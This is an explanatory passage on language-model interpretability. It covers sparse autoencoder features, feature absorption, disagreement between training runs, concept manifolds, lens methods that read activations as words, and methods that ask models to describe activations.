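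The tool also affects the layout. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, calculate the interference between two features as

overlap of the patterns × how often both are active × average product of their strengths

Two features that overlap by 0.5 but never occur together don't interfere. If two features overlap by 0.1, are active together on 20% of tokens, and have strengths whose product averages 4, their interference is 0.08. In tests on a small Pythia model, tightly constrained autoencoders pushed apart features that were often active together, while less constrained ones let helpful overlaps remain. Two features from the same language model may therefore be closer together in one dictionary than in another.

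### Features during training

Dictionaries trained on checkpoints can show roughly when kinds of concept appear. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained a separate dictionary for each of six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, from step 10 to step 988,240. The model's corpus was mostly English and Japanese. Each dictionary had 32,768 entries and kept only the 32 strongest active on any token.

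The researchers sorted all the features by the language of the texts that activated them. Early in training, most features responded to both English and Japanese, but to random fragments of text. In the middle of training, more features responded to only one language. At step 10,000, for example, one responded to "known" in phrases such as "also known as", and another to the Japanese word for equipment. Towards the end, the share of features that responded to both languages rose again, and these now responded to recognizable concepts. One responded wherever a text defined a term, in either language.

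The researchers also judged 100 features from each checkpoint by hand. Features that respond to a single token became common first, and features that respond to a shared meaning increased later. This fits Anthropic's finding that training passages have more influence on answers in other languages when the model is larger. Both results suggest that linking languages takes a model more learning than picking up the languages themselves.

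A hundred features are a small sample, and the judgements were subjective, as Inaba and colleagues admit. The text they chose may also have shaped the features. They used the first 64 tokens of Wikipedia articles, which nearly always define something, so finding definitions is unsurprising.

Separate dictionaries are also hard to compare, because feature 9 at one checkpoint is unrelated to feature 9 at the next. Crosscoders avoid this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints and giving each feature a separate rebuilding pattern at every checkpoint. If a feature's pattern has almost no length at an early checkpoint, the feature had not yet formed. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), Ge and colleagues used crosscoders to follow features through pretraining and found that most began to form around the same point, with more complex ones appearing later.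 Such studies are still rare. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly applied sparse autoencoders to finished models.

### Different runs, different dictionaries

Training a dictionary again on the same model often gives a different list of concepts, which is a reason to doubt that any one dictionary lists the concepts the model really uses. Costa and Tolooshams cite three studies in which separate runs produced different dictionaries. In one of them, Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting values, and about 30% of the features matched. Like two crawls of the same model, two dictionaries can each be reasonable and still overlap little, so a feature missing from one is weak evidence that the model lacks that concept.

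The penalty on active features also causes a problem called feature absorption. Suppose that a text about the Golden Gate Bridge activates two unrelated patterns of length one, a general pattern for bridges and a specific one for this bridge. Describing the text with two features gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single feature that combines both patterns can describe it at a strength of 1.41, which gives a penalty of only 1.41. The autoencoder therefore uses the combined feature, and its general bridge feature doesn't activate on the text. Anyone who used the general feature to find text about bridges would miss some of the clearest cases, and couldn't tell this from the feature's label.

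Larger dictionaries won't necessarily fix this. Zhang and colleagues prove that combining features can separate some concepts that a single feature cannot, but that the standard kind of autoencoder still cannot separate others. Hierarchies are the hardest case, where a feature has to separate a narrow concept from the rest of the broader concept that contains it.

Even untrained models can yield readable features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues applied the method to networks with random parameters and got features that automatic labelling rated about as interpretable as those of trained networks. A random network has learned nothing, but different words still produce different activations in it, so an autoencoder can pick out words and simple patterns in the text. A feature that responds to one word is therefore weak evidence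 of what a model learned in training. The addition feature is much stronger evidence, because changing it changed the model's answer in the expected way.

### Concepts on a curve

Temperatures, ages and days of the week don't fit well into a list of separate features, because neighbouring values shade into one another. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the activations for such concepts in Llama 3.1 8B lie along smooth curves and surfaces. Moving the activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" also changed the model's output probabilities gradually, so the model seems to use the curve.

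A dictionary can describe a circle of weekdays in two ways. A few features can work together as coordinates for the whole circle, or many features can each cover a short stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues found that autoencoders typically mix the two inefficiently, with too many features for some stretches and no clear separation between the features' roles.

A synthetic test with known curves, 128 activations and 512 dictionary entries showed this most clearly. The autoencoder captured the curves best when about four entries were active at once. With fewer, it split each curve among unrelated groups of entries, and with more, many redundant entries responded to every point. The curves could still be recovered afterwards by grouping entries that tended to be active together or to exclude each other. On real models, features with mixed meanings make this method unreliable.

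Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this may also explain part of the disagreement between runs, since different runs could cut the same circle into tiles at different places. If so, the dictionaries differ but describe the same thing, and researchers should compare groups of features. This explanation would not cover absorption.

### Discovering and measuring

Simpler methods have also matched or beaten sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. Peng and colleagues review two large comparisons. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on a sparse autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. In the other, Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts, and four simpler methods, including asking a language model, detected them better than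 sparse autoencoders did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at making a model mention a chosen subject. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

Peng and colleagues reply that in all these tests the researcher already knew which concept to look for. A rebuilt activation can't contain more information than the original, so there was little reason to expect the dictionary to do better. But a researcher has to choose a concept before using a probe. They argue that dictionaries are most useful for finding concepts that aren't known in advance, such as those that predict that readers will click on a headline, or those a model uses to add two numbers.

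Their distinction helps with mapping a model, where the aim is to find what nobody thought to ask about, though it doesn't remove the objections. A dictionary that changes from run to run can still suggest good candidates, but it can't show that the list is complete or how common each concept is. Researchers who find an interesting feature would do well to build a probe for the same concept and check whether changing the activations has the expected effect.

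### Putting activations into words

Another approach uses the model's own vocabulary instead of the dictionary. The last step of a language model multiplies the final activations by a table to get a score for every token. An older technique, the logit lens, applies that table to activations from earlier layers, as if the remaining layers were skipped. It works fairly well near the end of the model but poorly in earlier layers, because they use different patterns for the same things.

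*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper that Anthropic published in July 2026, corrects for this with what it calls the Jacobian lens. The researchers measured how a small change in a layer's activations would change the final activations, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these derivatives over 1,000 texts to get one table J for each layer:

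scores = W × normalise(J × activations)

W is the table the model uses to score tokens. Such activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce the highest-scoring tokens at some point. The paper credits Hernandez and colleagues with using such derivatives earlier for single relations, such as that between musicians and their instruments.

In one test, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose a sport silently and then name it. "Soccer" scored highly just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer pattern with an equally strong rugby pattern, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's top five candidates 88% of the time.

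The patterns that the lens detects account for only 6% to 7% of the variation in the activations for a typical concept. Swapping only this small part brought the new word into the top five on 59% of trials, while swapping the rest at equal strength did so on 5%. The effect of swapping the rest vanished when the researchers also kept it from feeding back into the small part. This is good evidence that the model's answers about what it has chosen depend on the small part.

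Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes swapping one concept for another while the model is working out an answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens gives "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the model's answer from 8 to 6. Swapping France for China changes its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all at once.

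Anthropic concludes that the model can't hold a separate copy of the country for each kind of question. This is compatible with the results of Elhelo and colleagues, who could switch off a fact for one kind of question and leave it intact for others. The swap changes which country the question is about, but it doesn't show whether the model then retrieves Beijing and the yuan from one store or several.

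### What the lens leaves out

The lens shows only what a model is using at a given moment, which is much less than it has stored. The researchers estimate that no more than about 25 of these word patterns are meaningfully active at once. When they removed the strongest ones, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its score on multi-step problems fell almost to zero. They also swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in it, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A lens that reads words would miss most of what the model has learned about writing Spanish.

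The lens also covers only concepts that fit into a single token, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The lens always produces a ranked list of words, even where there is nothing meaningful to read, so the user has to judge whether the list makes sense.

Some of the words come from training after pretraining. When a user mentioned a dangerous dose of medication, "WARNING" appeared while the finished model was still processing the message. In the pretrained-only version, it appeared once the model began to write a reply. Comparing the two versions can help distinguish between what a model learned from its corpus and what its developers taught it later, but outsiders can do this only if both versions are available.

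Nearly all of these results come from Anthropic's closed models. The company has released its code, and Neuronpedia offers a version for open-weight models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also works through a small example on an open model.

### Asking about activations

A list of single words can be hard to interpret, so some researchers train language models to describe activations in full sentences. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained models to accept activations as part of their input and answer ordinary questions about them. To check the answers, they used models fine-tuned to hold information that wasn't in the prompt, such as a secret word, so they knew the right answers.

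The answering model may invent a plausible reply. If the activations come from a sentence about France, it can produce "Paris" from its own training, even if the other model never computed it. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that such methods could do well on existing tests without access to the other model's activations. A fair test therefore needs a control in which the answering model receives only the text, and questions that it can't answer from the text alone.

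Asking a model about its own activations raises a similar problem. In another of Anthropic's experiments, researchers told a model that someone might have implanted a thought and asked it to report the thought. When they implanted one, such as "lightning", the model named it in most trials. When they implanted nothing and started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, its most likely answer was "elephant". The lens had already picked up "elephant" while the model was processing the question. The word came from the model's activations, but it didn't describe an implanted thought, because there was none.
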